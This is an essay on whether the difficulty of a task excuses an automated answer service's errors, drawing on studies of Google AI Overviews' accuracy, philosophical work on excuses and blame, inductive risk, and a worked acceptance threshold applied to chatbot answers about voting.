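# Whether a hard task excuses an automated system's errors, and how reliability standards for information services are set

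## What the question is, and the terms needed to answer it

AI Overviews are short machine-written answers that Google has shown above the ordinary links on many of its search pages since 2024. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes them from web pages that the search engine retrieves. Some of these answers are wrong, and people who run or defend such services usually reply that the task is hard and nobody should expect perfection. The makers of flight charts, captions and credit reports can say the same, so the question of when difficulty excuses errors is not limited to AI. Overviews are a good place to start because more than two billion people a month see them and outsiders have tried to measure how often they are wrong.

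### What Oumi measured

Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the best-known test at the request of The New York Times. It entered into Google the questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one settled answer each, which OpenAI had compiled to test language models. A program saved each overview and the passages it linked to. An OpenAI model compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's model HallOumi++ checked whether the linked passages supported each claim. Oumi analysed 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

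The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. They also became harder to check. The linked sources failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Oumi found that only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported. It graded only the answer to the question, so an overview that gave the right date but added a false remark counted as correct.

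One error was the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, which Google's overview gave as 1987 instead of 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Google rejected the study, objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that one AI graded another, and that people do not search Google for such things. The wrong reference answers probably matter little, since Oumi points out that Gemini models score within about three points of their usual result on the fact-checked subset of questions that Google prefers. AI graders do make mistakes, and Oumi's staff checked some of the verdicts by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they found no false positives from HallOumi and about 3% false negatives, which is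 encouraging but a small sample for judging thousands of searches.

The complaint about realism is more serious. OpenAI kept only questions that one of its earlier models had got wrong, and Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the complaint was "somewhat valid". The 9% error rate therefore applies to a set of difficult trivia questions. The rate on ordinary searches could be much lower, or higher for some kinds of question, and Google has not published a full, independently verified figure of its own. Google says that overviews meet "the same high-quality bar" as its other search features, but that claim is hard to assess without knowing what the standard is.

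A later study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), used real searches and measured whether the cited pages supported the overviews' claims. The researchers ran 55,393 trending queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of them, and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. They found no clear support for 11.0%, including 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. The 11.0% figure may be too high, since they did not read cited social-media pages; if those pages had supported every doubtful claim they could have, it would drop to about 5.3%. Oumi had put unsupported claims at a third, but it used different queries and a stricter test, since it checked only the passages that the links pointed to. Neither figure measures how often Google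 is wrong, because a claim can be true without support from the cited page, or match the page and be false because the page is mistaken.

### Rates, counts and the risk to one person

An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong on a stated test, under a stated rule for what counts as wrong. Most headlines about Oumi's test reported a count instead. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and the Times concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

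Estimates of how many wrong answers Google's AI Overviews give rest on poor inputs. TechSpot gives a figure of 57 million an hour, which follows only if every search shows an overview and one overview in ten is wrong. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of all searches show one and arrives at about 616 million wrong answers a day, or 26 million an hour. Replacing that half with the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues observed gives about 7 million an hour, though their trending queries are not a representative sample of all searches. All three estimates also apply an error rate from SimpleQA to searches very unlike SimpleQA's questions.

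The number of errors also grows with a service's popularity. A service that erred once in a thousand answers would produce 2.5 billion wrong ones a year if it answered half of Google's searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate. He seems right about total harm, and scale also affects how much effort Google owes, since a single improvement reaches every user. But Google's answers are still as reliable as those of a small service with the same error rate.

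An individual user has a different question, which is how often their own answers will be wrong. If Chandler's 616 million daily errors were spread evenly over two billion users, each would get about one wrong answer every three days. If someone relies on *n* answers, each with an independent 9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.91ⁿ, or 9% for one answer and 61% for ten. Whether an error matters depends on what the person asked; a wrong year for a museum, for example, does most people no harm.

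Averages of this kind are least informative about an affected third party, meaning someone harmed by a wrong answer to a question they did not ask. Suppose an overview falsely describes a shopkeeper as a convicted fraudster. If the system repeats the mistake, nearly everyone who looks up the shopkeeper will see it, however good the overall rate. The mistake may instead appear only some of the time, because Google can generate a new answer to an identical search seconds later. Chatbots have a similar problem. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put 22 questions to several of them every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear inconsistencies.

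### Three questions behind one reply

Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) said the February result of 91% did not seem very inaccurate. Someone who adds that the questions were difficult is claiming that "91% is good for a hard task". People can use that claim to answer at least three questions, and it answers some much better than others.

One question is whether the wrong answers are defective. They are, however hard the task is. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes Oumi's search for the river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Ninety-one correct answers to other questions don't help a user who relies on that one.

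Another question is whether the blame lies with the provider, the company or public body that offers the service and is accountable for it. Difficulty plausibly matters here, because we blame people less for failing at something almost anyone would have failed at, provided they tried properly.

Another question is whether the service was fit to be offered at all. Answering it requires an acceptance threshold, the level of reliability a service must reach before a provider may offer it or a user may rely on it. A figure such as 91% does not set that threshold, since it might be ample for pub trivia and unacceptable for drug doses. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media made a judgment of this kind in July 2026, rating Google's search AI an "Unacceptable Risk" for children after running more than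 2,600 searches from child accounts. Google disputes the report. Evidence that its engineers worked carefully would not settle the dispute, because the care taken in building a service does not determine whether it is fit for children.

### Excuse and justification

The philosopher J. L. Austin's lecture "A Plea for Excuses", collected in *Philosophical Papers* (1961), separates two ways of answering an accusation. Someone who dropped a tea-tray might explain that an emotional storm was about to break out. They admit to dropping the tray but maintain that it was a sensible thing to do. If they explain instead that there was a wasp, they concede that dropping the tray was bad but deny that they were fully responsible for it.

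The storm is a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, all things considered. The wasp is an excuse, which reduces or removes blame for something that was still wrong or defective. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers have struggled to agree on exactly how the two differ, and Austin allowed that some pleas, such as provocation, fall between them. The rough distinction is still good enough to sort most of what providers say.

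Saying "the task was hard" about the river at Goldsboro is an excuse, which admits that the answer was wrong. "People are better off with overviews than without them" is a justification, which defends the decision to offer the service despite its errors. The two need different evidence, and a defender who switches between them mid-argument can seem to have proved both. To support the excuse, Google would have to show what care it took and what more it could have done. For the justification, it would have to show what users gain and lose compared with what they would otherwise have relied on. The Decoder rightly notes that Oumi's test made no such comparison.

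Austin also notes that few excuses clear a person completely. Someone who pleads clumsiness still admits to being clumsy, and a provider that pleads difficulty admits to taking on work it could not do reliably. Austin adds that excuses stop being acceptable as the damage gets worse. We can excuse treading on a snail by saying we did it inadvertently, but the same plea does not excuse treading on a baby, even if it is true, because anyone walking near a baby ought to be looking.

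### Why the provider answers for the software

When people say "the AI got it wrong", they identify a cause, as they do when they say the brakes were to blame for a crash. The kind of blame that can be excused requires someone who could have taken more care and whom others can ask for reasons. For overviews, those people work at Google. They chose the model, put its answers above every other result, where readers look first, and control when an overview appears. Google's stated policy, which Xu and colleagues quote, is to show one where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". "The model hallucinated" therefore explains an error without excusing it, because the provider chose to use the model.

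Others may share the fault with Google. A website may have published the false date, and a user may have ignored the small-print advice to double-check. Courts have begun to decide how to divide responsibility, and *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports one ruling against Google.

### Hard for whom?

The difficulty of a task is the likelihood of failing at it, which always depends on who or what is attempting it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally is hard for people but easy for a pocket calculator. Nobody would excuse a 9% error rate in a calculator just because most people would make more errors.

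Other tasks are hard for the best available system, whether or not people find them hard. Answering obscure factual questions without looking anything up was still hard for a leading language model when Oumi ran its tests. In Google's own evaluation, Gemini 3 working without search was wrong 28% of the time, The Star reports, while a person with a browser could have looked up most such facts. Still other tasks are impossible by any method, such as predicting the winning numbers in next week's lottery.

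A provider who calls a task "hard" may mean one of three things, and each supports a different conclusion. If people find the task hard, that explains why they want help with it, but the provider might still have been able to do better. If the best available system would also have failed, no rival could have avoided the error except by declining to answer. If prediction is impossible, a wrong answer doesn't show that the method was bad, but a provider whose system confidently predicts lottery numbers has made a different mistake by letting it answer.

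Systems sometimes fail on questions that don't seem hard in any sense. Oumi searched for the year in which the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's overview stated that there was no record of the induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees. Anyone who opened the page could have found his name in a minute or so. This one answer cannot establish whether the best systems of the time would also have got the question wrong, but it shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove a question is hard.

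### Four views

On one view, difficulty excuses a provider's errors if the provider took reasonable care. A second view is that the required reliability depends on the stakes, meaning the harm a wrong answer does to the people it affects, and that a provider who cannot meet that standard should not attempt the task, however hard it is. Others think a service need only be better than the alternative, meaning whatever its users would rely on if it gave no answer, whether that is another source, a professional, or nothing. Some rely on disclaimers, arguing that a user who knows the service makes mistakes and uses it anyway has accepted them.

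## The view that difficulty excuses a careful provider

A provider who pleads difficulty usually starts from a principle nearly everyone accepts, that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. No known method makes a language model right every time, so a company can't owe its users perfect answers. The provider then argues that even when doing better was possible, the company deserves less blame the harder it was to do better. If the company chose good methods, tested them and fixed the problems it found, the remaining errors are unfortunate, but nobody should blame it for them.

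Bjornsson (2022) defines blame in a way that supports this reasoning. People are blameworthy for something bad when they responded to moral values less well than the standards for them require, and that shortfall explains the bad thing in a normal way. On this definition, someone who responds to the available reasons as well as anyone can demand is not to blame when things go wrong anyway. If Google's engineers did everything that anyone could fairly ask, and an overview still gave the wrong year for Bob Marley's museum, the error would come from the limits of the technology and not from a shortfall in anyone's conduct. This conclusion depends on what anyone could fairly ask, and most of the disagreement is over what that includes.

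### What "ought implies can" covers

The provider starts from the principle that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do, which philosophers call "ought implies can". For example, a passenger whose train is stuck in a tunnel has no duty to be across town in five minutes.

The principle still allows strict reliability standards for an answer service. Suppose each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right, errors are independent, and no method does better. The chance of at least one error in a thousand answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in a million answers an error is all but certain. Nobody could have a duty to run this service without ever making a mistake. But the provider could have a duty to keep its long-run error rate below 0.2%, because it can do that. It could even have a duty not to offer the service until 99.99% of answers are right, because it can withhold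 the service even though it can't make it that reliable.

The principle also doesn't help with tasks that are merely hard, since a hard task is still possible. It excuses either completely or not at all, while the second half of the provider's plea needs an excuse that comes in degrees. Philosophers usually credit the principle to Kant, who held that every human action is either entirely free or entirely the product of natural necessity. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues that this view leaves him unable to explain how people can be more or less responsible.

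Impossibility and difficulty also differ in whether there is a wrong to excuse. *The Power of Excuses* imagines a murderer who drugs a bystander, wraps the bystander's fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger. The bystander did nothing, and so needs no excuse for the killing. Similarly, a provider that failed to do the impossible broke no duty, even though its answer was wrong. But a provider that failed to do something it could and should have done, however hard, broke a duty and needs an excuse.

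Tessman, whose books include *When Doing the Right Thing Is Impossible* (2017), rejects the principle and holds that people are sometimes morally required to do things they cannot do. Providers don't need to settle that dispute, because few of the complaints against them are about failing to do the impossible. They need to explain why difficulty short of impossibility reduces blame, and philosophers have offered several explanations.

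### Why difficulty might reduce blame

*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) compares two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has been suffering from depression and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas was watching a favourite film and didn't feel like coming. Both could still respond to reasons, since either would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire. Both are therefore responsible to some degree, but Thomas seems more to blame.

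Coates and Swenson explain the difference by asking how much would have had to change for each friend to come. Thomas might have come if the evening's television had been duller, but it would have taken something like the fire to bring Marcia. In this context, they define difficulty as the distance between the actual situation and the nearest one in which the person acts on a good reason. On their account, a person is less to blame when that distance is greater.

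This measure is useful for judging organisations. If one bad headline would have made a firm fix a fault, fixing it was easy in the relevant sense, whatever the firm says about the state of the art. The measure is less useful for judging a firm that has already acted on good reasons and still fails. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) argues that even for individuals, blame depends partly on how difficult the right action is and how much the person would have to sacrifice to do it. Nelkin thinks no measure of responsiveness to reasons, however fine-grained, captures this.

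Nelkin also considers a simpler explanation based on quality of will, meaning how much concern for others someone's conduct shows. On this explanation, difficulty matters only as evidence of that concern. A person might do an easy thing and a hard thing out of the same deep concern and deserve the same praise for both, but only the hard one shows others how deep the concern is.

Hannah Tierney accepts that difficulty matters and adds that blame also depends on how good someone's reasons for acting were. Suppose two firms release answer services before finishing testing, and finishing would have been equally hard for both. One wanted to get flood advice out before the rainy season, while the other wanted to spoil a rival's announcement. Most people would blame the second firm more, which difficulty alone can't explain.

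For Gwen Bradford, a task's difficulty depends on the effort it requires, perhaps because it is complex or takes a great deal of knowledge. But in "Hard to Know" (2017), Bradford denies that difficulty by itself reduces blame. Whether it does depends on where the difficulty comes from for the particular person.

Hartford (2022) argues in *Difficulty & quality of will* that difficulty reduces blame only when it makes us less sure that the person cared too little. Suppose you promise to attend a friend's piano recital. If a snowstorm stops the trains and you stay at home, your friend may blame you less, because someone who cared enough could still have stayed in. But if the evening is warm and the journey simple, and going would take a huge effort only because you find supporting your friends such a chore, the difficulty doesn't reduce your blame, because it comes from caring too little.

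How much care someone must take depends partly on their role. Hartford gives the example of the film *Force Majeure*, in which a father runs from an avalanche and leaves his wife and children at the table. A waiter who ran would not have wronged them. Professional roles can also raise the standard, as they did for the captain of the *Costa Concordia*, who left in a lifeboat while many people were still on board. The danger of staying did little to excuse him. A provider that presents itself as a source of answers also takes on a role, though usually a much less demanding one.

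Effort is also different from luck. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, imagines a dying boy, Peter, who asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. Both parents fail. The father is to blame because he could have done his task if he had been willing to work, but the mother may have tried as hard as anyone could. Some errors in an answer service are like the father's failure, because more work would have prevented them. Others are more like the mother's, because no amount of willingness on the provider's part would have guaranteed success. Someone looking at a single wrong answer often can't tell which kind of error it is.

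### The case against the Difficulty Thesis

In *The illusion of the relevance of difficulty in evaluations of moral responsibility* (2025, listed on PhilPeople), Asia Ferrin argues that the "Difficulty Thesis" is false. Ferrin uses this name for the common intuition that the harder it is to do right, the more praise someone deserves for succeeding and the less blame for failing.

The thesis has to concern difficulty for the person we are judging, since dunking a basketball is easy for LeBron James and hard for nearly everyone else. Ferrin argues that even then, nobody has adequately explained why difficulty as such should matter. If hard actions matter because they show deeper concern, then the concern earns the praise, and difficulty is an unreliable measure of it. If we simply add effort to the list of things that earn credit, we have assumed the thesis instead of defending it. In Ferrin's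 view, Bradford's appeal to the sources of difficulty doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know why some sources reduce blame and others don't.

Ferrin argues that the thesis seems so obvious because we use difficulty as a rule of thumb for judging whether someone was careful. People who fail at hard things were often careful, unlike many who fail at easy things, so we come to treat difficulty as if it mattered in itself.

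Ferrin does allow difficulty to affect how we praise and blame people, as distinct from what they deserve. We might praise a colleague's kindness because we want more of it in meetings, without thinking the colleague deserves more credit than someone who is always kind. Similarly, a regulator might go easy on a firm that attempted a hard and useful service, to avoid deterring others from trying, and still think the firm just as blameworthy as an equally careless one with an easier job. Such leniency is a policy and should be judged by its effects.

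The best reply to Ferrin is that nobody can assess concern without considering how hard it would have been to act on it. Someone who won't cross the street to help you shows less regard for you than someone who won't cross a mountain range. Hartford adds that difficulty may affect concern as well as reveal it. A husband who nurses his wife through a long illness may come to care for her in a way that would not have been possible without the ordeal. If so, difficulty changes how much concern an action can express.

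I find the reply persuasive against the claim that difficulty is irrelevant, but it doesn't successfully defend the provider's version of the thesis. Suppose two firms skip the same week of testing for the same bad reason. One sells a currency converter and the other sells summaries of court judgments. Although summarising judgments is much harder, it would be odd to blame the second firm less. Ferrin can say both showed the same lack of concern. Nelkin can agree that the second firm is no less blameworthy, because the testing each firm skipped was equally easy for both.

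Blame therefore depends on how difficult it was to take the precaution that the provider left out, and the difficulty of the task is often a poor guide to that. A very hard task may have easy precautions. For example, the difficulty of summarising case law does not explain why nobody checked whether the cases existed.

### Which difficulties a provider brings on itself

People inside a company set budgets, approve launches and decide what to test, and those decisions show fairly well what they put first. That is probably enough to apply the accounts above to a company, even though it has no will in the way a person does. One problem with the excuse is that the same decisions can create much of the difficulty the company later cites.

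Some difficulty is inherent in the task: any provider would face it, however much time and money it had. Web pages contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, as the Wikipedia page on Marley's museum did. People type two-word queries that could mean several things. Facts may change after a page is written. A provider can handle these problems better or worse, but it did not cause them.

Other difficulty comes from the provider's own choices. A firm that sets its launch date to match a rival's will have less time to find faults. If it also caps spending on each answer, the system may have to skip a second check against the source. A service that works well for film trivia becomes much harder to run when the provider opens it to questions about medicines. By launch day, the engineers see these choices as fixed parts of the job. They may be working as hard as they can, and telling the truth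 when they say that nobody in their position could have done more. But a year earlier, the company could have chosen a later launch, a higher spending limit or a narrower range of topics.

A rough test is to ask whether the error would still have been likely if the provider had had another six months, twice the money or half the subjects to cover. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to answer this. For example, more checking could probably have caught the mistake about Yo-Yo Ma's induction, but it is harder to say whether Google could check that closely across billions of searches at a cost anyone would pay.

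Coates and Swenson note that you can't escape an obligation by tying yourself to a chair. They apply this to a racist who has dulled his sense of what he owes other people by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts. His insensitivity is now real, but it hardly reduces his responsibility, because he caused it. Coates and Swenson admit that they can't fully say how the earlier choice must be linked to the later failure, but they expect that the person must have been able to foresee the result. That condition seems fair for companies too. A company that chooses a small testing budget can foresee that it will miss faults, but an unexpected change in how websites present their pages may be nobody's fault.

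Ordinary negligence is an even closer parallel. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have lived if she had used the procedure for infants. Anne didn't know that procedure because she had left her training for ten minutes to smoke, aware that she might miss something important. She did the best she could with what she knew. It is debatable whether she is to blame for the death itself or only for leaving the class, but either way her ignorance is a poor excuse. A provider has a similarly poor excuse if its engineers did their best after its managers had cut the testing. The fault may also lie earlier, in the decision to take on the task at all.

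Some constraints are hard to classify. If a legislature underfunds a public weather service, much of the blame for the service's errors should move to the legislature. Companies often say that competition is a similar constraint, because a firm that waits will lose its market to one that doesn't. The pressure is real, and giving up revenue is a sacrifice of the kind Nelkin has in mind, but we regularly ask firms to make such sacrifices. A restaurant whose fridge has broken has to throw the fish away, even if the restaurant next door is open and full. And if managers find delay hard mainly because their bonuses depend on the launch, their difficulty is much like that of the friend who finds recitals a chore.

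### A surgeon and a firm

Suppose a general surgeon is on duty at a small hospital when a man arrives with a torn artery. He will die within the hour unless it is repaired, and the nearest vascular specialist is two hours away. The surgeon has assisted with this repair but never led it. She knows that surgeons with her experience fail at it about three times in ten. She operates, damages a nerve, and the man survives with a permanently weak leg.

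Suppose a firm sells hospitals a service that answers questions about which drugs are safe to take together. In the firm's own tests, 6% of the answers are wrong. Having pharmacists review the material behind the answers would reduce that to about 1% but delay the launch by four months. The firm has told investors that it will launch in spring, and it does so without the review. A nurse follows a wrong answer, and a patient ends up in intensive care.

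Both can say that the task was hard and that they did their best with what they had. The surgeon's excuse is much better, even though she expected to fail five times as often. She didn't choose the injury, the hour or the distance to the specialist, and the man would have died if she hadn't operated. Her decision to operate was right and needs no excuse, though she may need one for what happened to the nerve. The firm's engineers might have worked as carefully as she did, but the firm could have spent four months on review and knew roughly what would happen if it didn't. The difficulty of judging drug interactions explains some of the remaining 1%, but it can't excuse the other five percentage points.

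Whether the provider is a person or a company makes little difference. If the surgeon had skipped the hospital's emergency training to play golf, she would lose part of her excuse, as Anne does. A firm that put out a rough translation service after an earthquake, when no interpreters could reach the area, would have an excuse for many of its mistakes. Negligence law also makes some allowance for emergencies, though less for those that defendants create themselves.

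### Why less blame does not mean a lower threshold

Even if the surgeon is blameless, a 30% failure rate is still unacceptable for that operation. A hospital would be doing something badly wrong if it scheduled her to perform it on patients who could safely wait for a specialist. Her excuse for what she did that night is no reason to change the standard for planned surgery.

*The Power of Excuses* helps to explain why. An excuse applies only when someone has fallen short of a standard, and if it also lowered the standard, there would be nothing left to excuse. In the paper's example, a witness gives false testimony after the police intimidate her, which helps to convict an innocent person. The pressure may excuse her, but the testimony is still false. A court that learned of the intimidation would have a reason to throw the testimony out, not to accept a lower standard of truth from frightened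 witnesses.

Blame is a separate question from fitness for use. A learner driver who fails the test because of a migraine isn't to blame but still doesn't get a licence. A careless company might license an excellent model, test nothing, and by luck offer a service that is reliable enough for its purpose. The company deserves blame for the risk it took, but once users learn how accurate the service is, the company's carelessness is no reason to avoid it.

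What a provider promises also matters, and people usually promise results. *The Power of Excuses* notes that we would be suspicious of a partner who promised to choose to pick up the child from nursery but wouldn't promise to pick up the child. A firm that advertises dependable answers has likewise promised more than its best efforts. It could promise only its best efforts if it said so plainly, and buyers could then decide whether those were good enough.

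Difficulty can still affect the threshold in another way. If nobody can do better than 94%, a 99% requirement will keep every such service off the market, which would be a mistake if people are better off with a 94% service than with none. But this would be a justification for accepting 94%, not an excuse, and the engineers' hours of work would not be evidence for it.

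## The view that stakes, not difficulty, set the bar

People who hold that stakes set the bar would base the reliability required of any consequential service on how much harm a wrong answer would do. To protect its patients, for example, a hospital might refuse to schedule a surgeon for a planned operation that she fails three times in ten, however hard she tries and however difficult the operation is.

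### How sure is sure enough

The core of the argument comes from the philosophy of science. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

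Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also run this risk earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin for two years. Pathologists have since classified the same slides of female rat livers at least three times, with different results. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. One who calls them all malignant will make dioxin look worse than it is, and industry will pay for needless regulation.

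Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas estimates that a single two-year study of 200 rats costs roughly $3 million. The expense explains why scientists have to choose which error to risk, but it doesn't make a missed cancer any less bad. If the toxin in Rudner's drug were very hard to detect, then unless patients had nothing else to take, most people would want the manufacturer to keep the drug off the shelves until it had a better test rather than settle for weaker evidence of safety.

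Douglas agrees with Hempel that the consequences of a mistake have no bearing on what is true. Someone who misses a registration deadline may lose their vote. That risk affects how much evidence someone should have before announcing a date, but it is not evidence about when the deadline falls. A travel blog may be good enough evidence for the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it would be a poor basis for telling someone when to register.

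The argument also applies to the design of machine-learning systems. In *Values and Inductive Risk in Machine Learning Modelling* (2021), Koray Karaca considers classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without a disease. Training a classifier means minimising a weighted total of its mistakes, so the developers need to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. They can't work this out from the data alone. Counting every mistake equally is also a judgment about how serious each kind is, and probably a bad one for cancer.

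### Reporting the odds instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. A doctor about to inoculate a child with polio vaccine needs to be surer that the batch is free of live virus than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" suits both. An answer service could likewise say that a deadline is 85% likely to be 5 October and let each user decide whether to check.

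Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 85% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 85%, and so has had to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. This isn't quite convincing, because people can be 85% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but repairs it by distinguishing private from public decisions. A forecaster, for example, might privately think the chance of a flood is between 10% and 30%. If the public bulletin allows only one figure, the forecaster has to consider whether it would be worse to alarm people needlessly or to leave them unprepared.

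Douglas makes two more arguments against leaving others to weigh the consequences of error. People treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it, so a scientist who can foresee the harm from a mistake shares responsibility for it. And a regulator who receives a tumour count can't see how the pathologists classified the borderline slides, so it is too late for the regulator to weigh the risks of misclassifying them.

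MacGillivray (2019) is closer to Jeffrey, and argues that value judgments belong in a structured analysis of the decision instead of being informally mixed into the assessment of risk. That is good advice for answer services, since outsiders can then dispute a provider's values without having to dispute its test results. But even if a service attached a perfectly accurate probability to every answer, its provider would still have to decide whether to offer the service, and for which questions.

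### Deriving the bar

A short calculation shows what that decision depends on. Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer and *c* the cost of a wrong one, both compared with having no answer at all. Let *a* be the value of the alternative on the same scale. If the service is right with probability *p*, an answer is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Answering is better than leaving the user to the alternative when

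*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *a*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4. For someone with no alternative, *a* is 0 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. If the person could use an official page worth 0.9, the threshold rises to 4.9/5, or 0.98. The table gives the thresholds for other values, with *b* = 1 throughout.

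| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | No alternative (*a* = 0) | Fair alternative (*a* = 0.5) | Good alternative (*a* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) proposes scoring language models by a version of the same rule. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the formula with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A target of 0.80 gives a penalty of 4 points.

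A hard task lowers *p*, the chance that the service is right, which makes the threshold harder to reach but doesn't directly change it. Difficulty can lower the threshold indirectly by reducing *a*, the value of the alternative, if a question is so hard that other sources answer it badly too. With *c* at 4, a fall in *a* from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.90.

This happens only if the question is also hard for the alternative. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that American election rules differ across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and that details such as deadlines and polling places change with every election cycle. That makes voting questions hard for a chatbot that serves the whole country. But a county election office only has to know the rules for one county, so its website can be very reliable no matter how hard the questions are for the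 chatbot.

The formula also poses a problem for the view that stakes set the bar, because the stakes sometimes cancel out. Suppose the alternative is another source that is right with probability *q*, and its right and wrong answers have the same consequences as the chatbot's. Then *a* = *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*, and the threshold simplifies to *q*. If a voter is going to follow some answer anyway, the chatbot only needs to be right more often than the source it replaces. Stakes affect the threshold when the user would otherwise do something safer, such as waiting or not taking the pills. Even when stakes don't affect the threshold, high stakes make each improvement in accuracy more valuable.

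### The test on voting questions

Voting questions are a useful test of the formula because mistakes can be harmful and several groups measured the error rates before the American midterm elections of November 2026. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* that Meta's chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave election day as November 4. The election was on November 3, so a voter who followed that answer would have turned up a day late.

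The largest of these tests covered seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dewey Digital, a consultancy, ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Its researchers took questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions and asked about every candidate in 63 close races and about voting rules. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

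Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If all seven services answered about the same number of these questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

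NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) included replies from two of the companies, neither of which cited the difficulty of the task. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, which suggests that at least some of Copilot's mistakes were avoidable.

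If a right answer is again assumed to be worth 1, a wrong one −4 and the official page 0.9, an answer from a service that is right 86% of the time, as the seven are together, is worth 0.86 − 0.14 × 4, or 0.30, on average. Nobody has measured these assumed values. The services' combined accuracy is above the 0.80 threshold for users with no alternative but well below the 0.98 needed to match the official page. On the same assumptions, an answer is worth about 0.50 from ChatGPT, −0.25 from Copilot and −0.67 from Claude, so even people with nowhere else to look would on average do better not to ask Copilot or Claude.

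Someone who thinks *c* = 4 is too harsh can work out how harmful a wrong answer must be for answering to do more harm than good. For users with no alternative, a chatbot that is wrong one time in three does net harm once a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. The threshold is three times as much for a chatbot that is wrong one time in four, and nine times as much for one that is wrong one time in ten.

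The result also depends on what counts as wrong. Gardner reports that only 5.9% of the October answers could lead a voter to make a mistake, such as missing a deadline or skipping a required step. If only those answers are scored as −4 and the other errors as 0, the average value rises from 0.30 to about 0.63, which is still less than 0.9.

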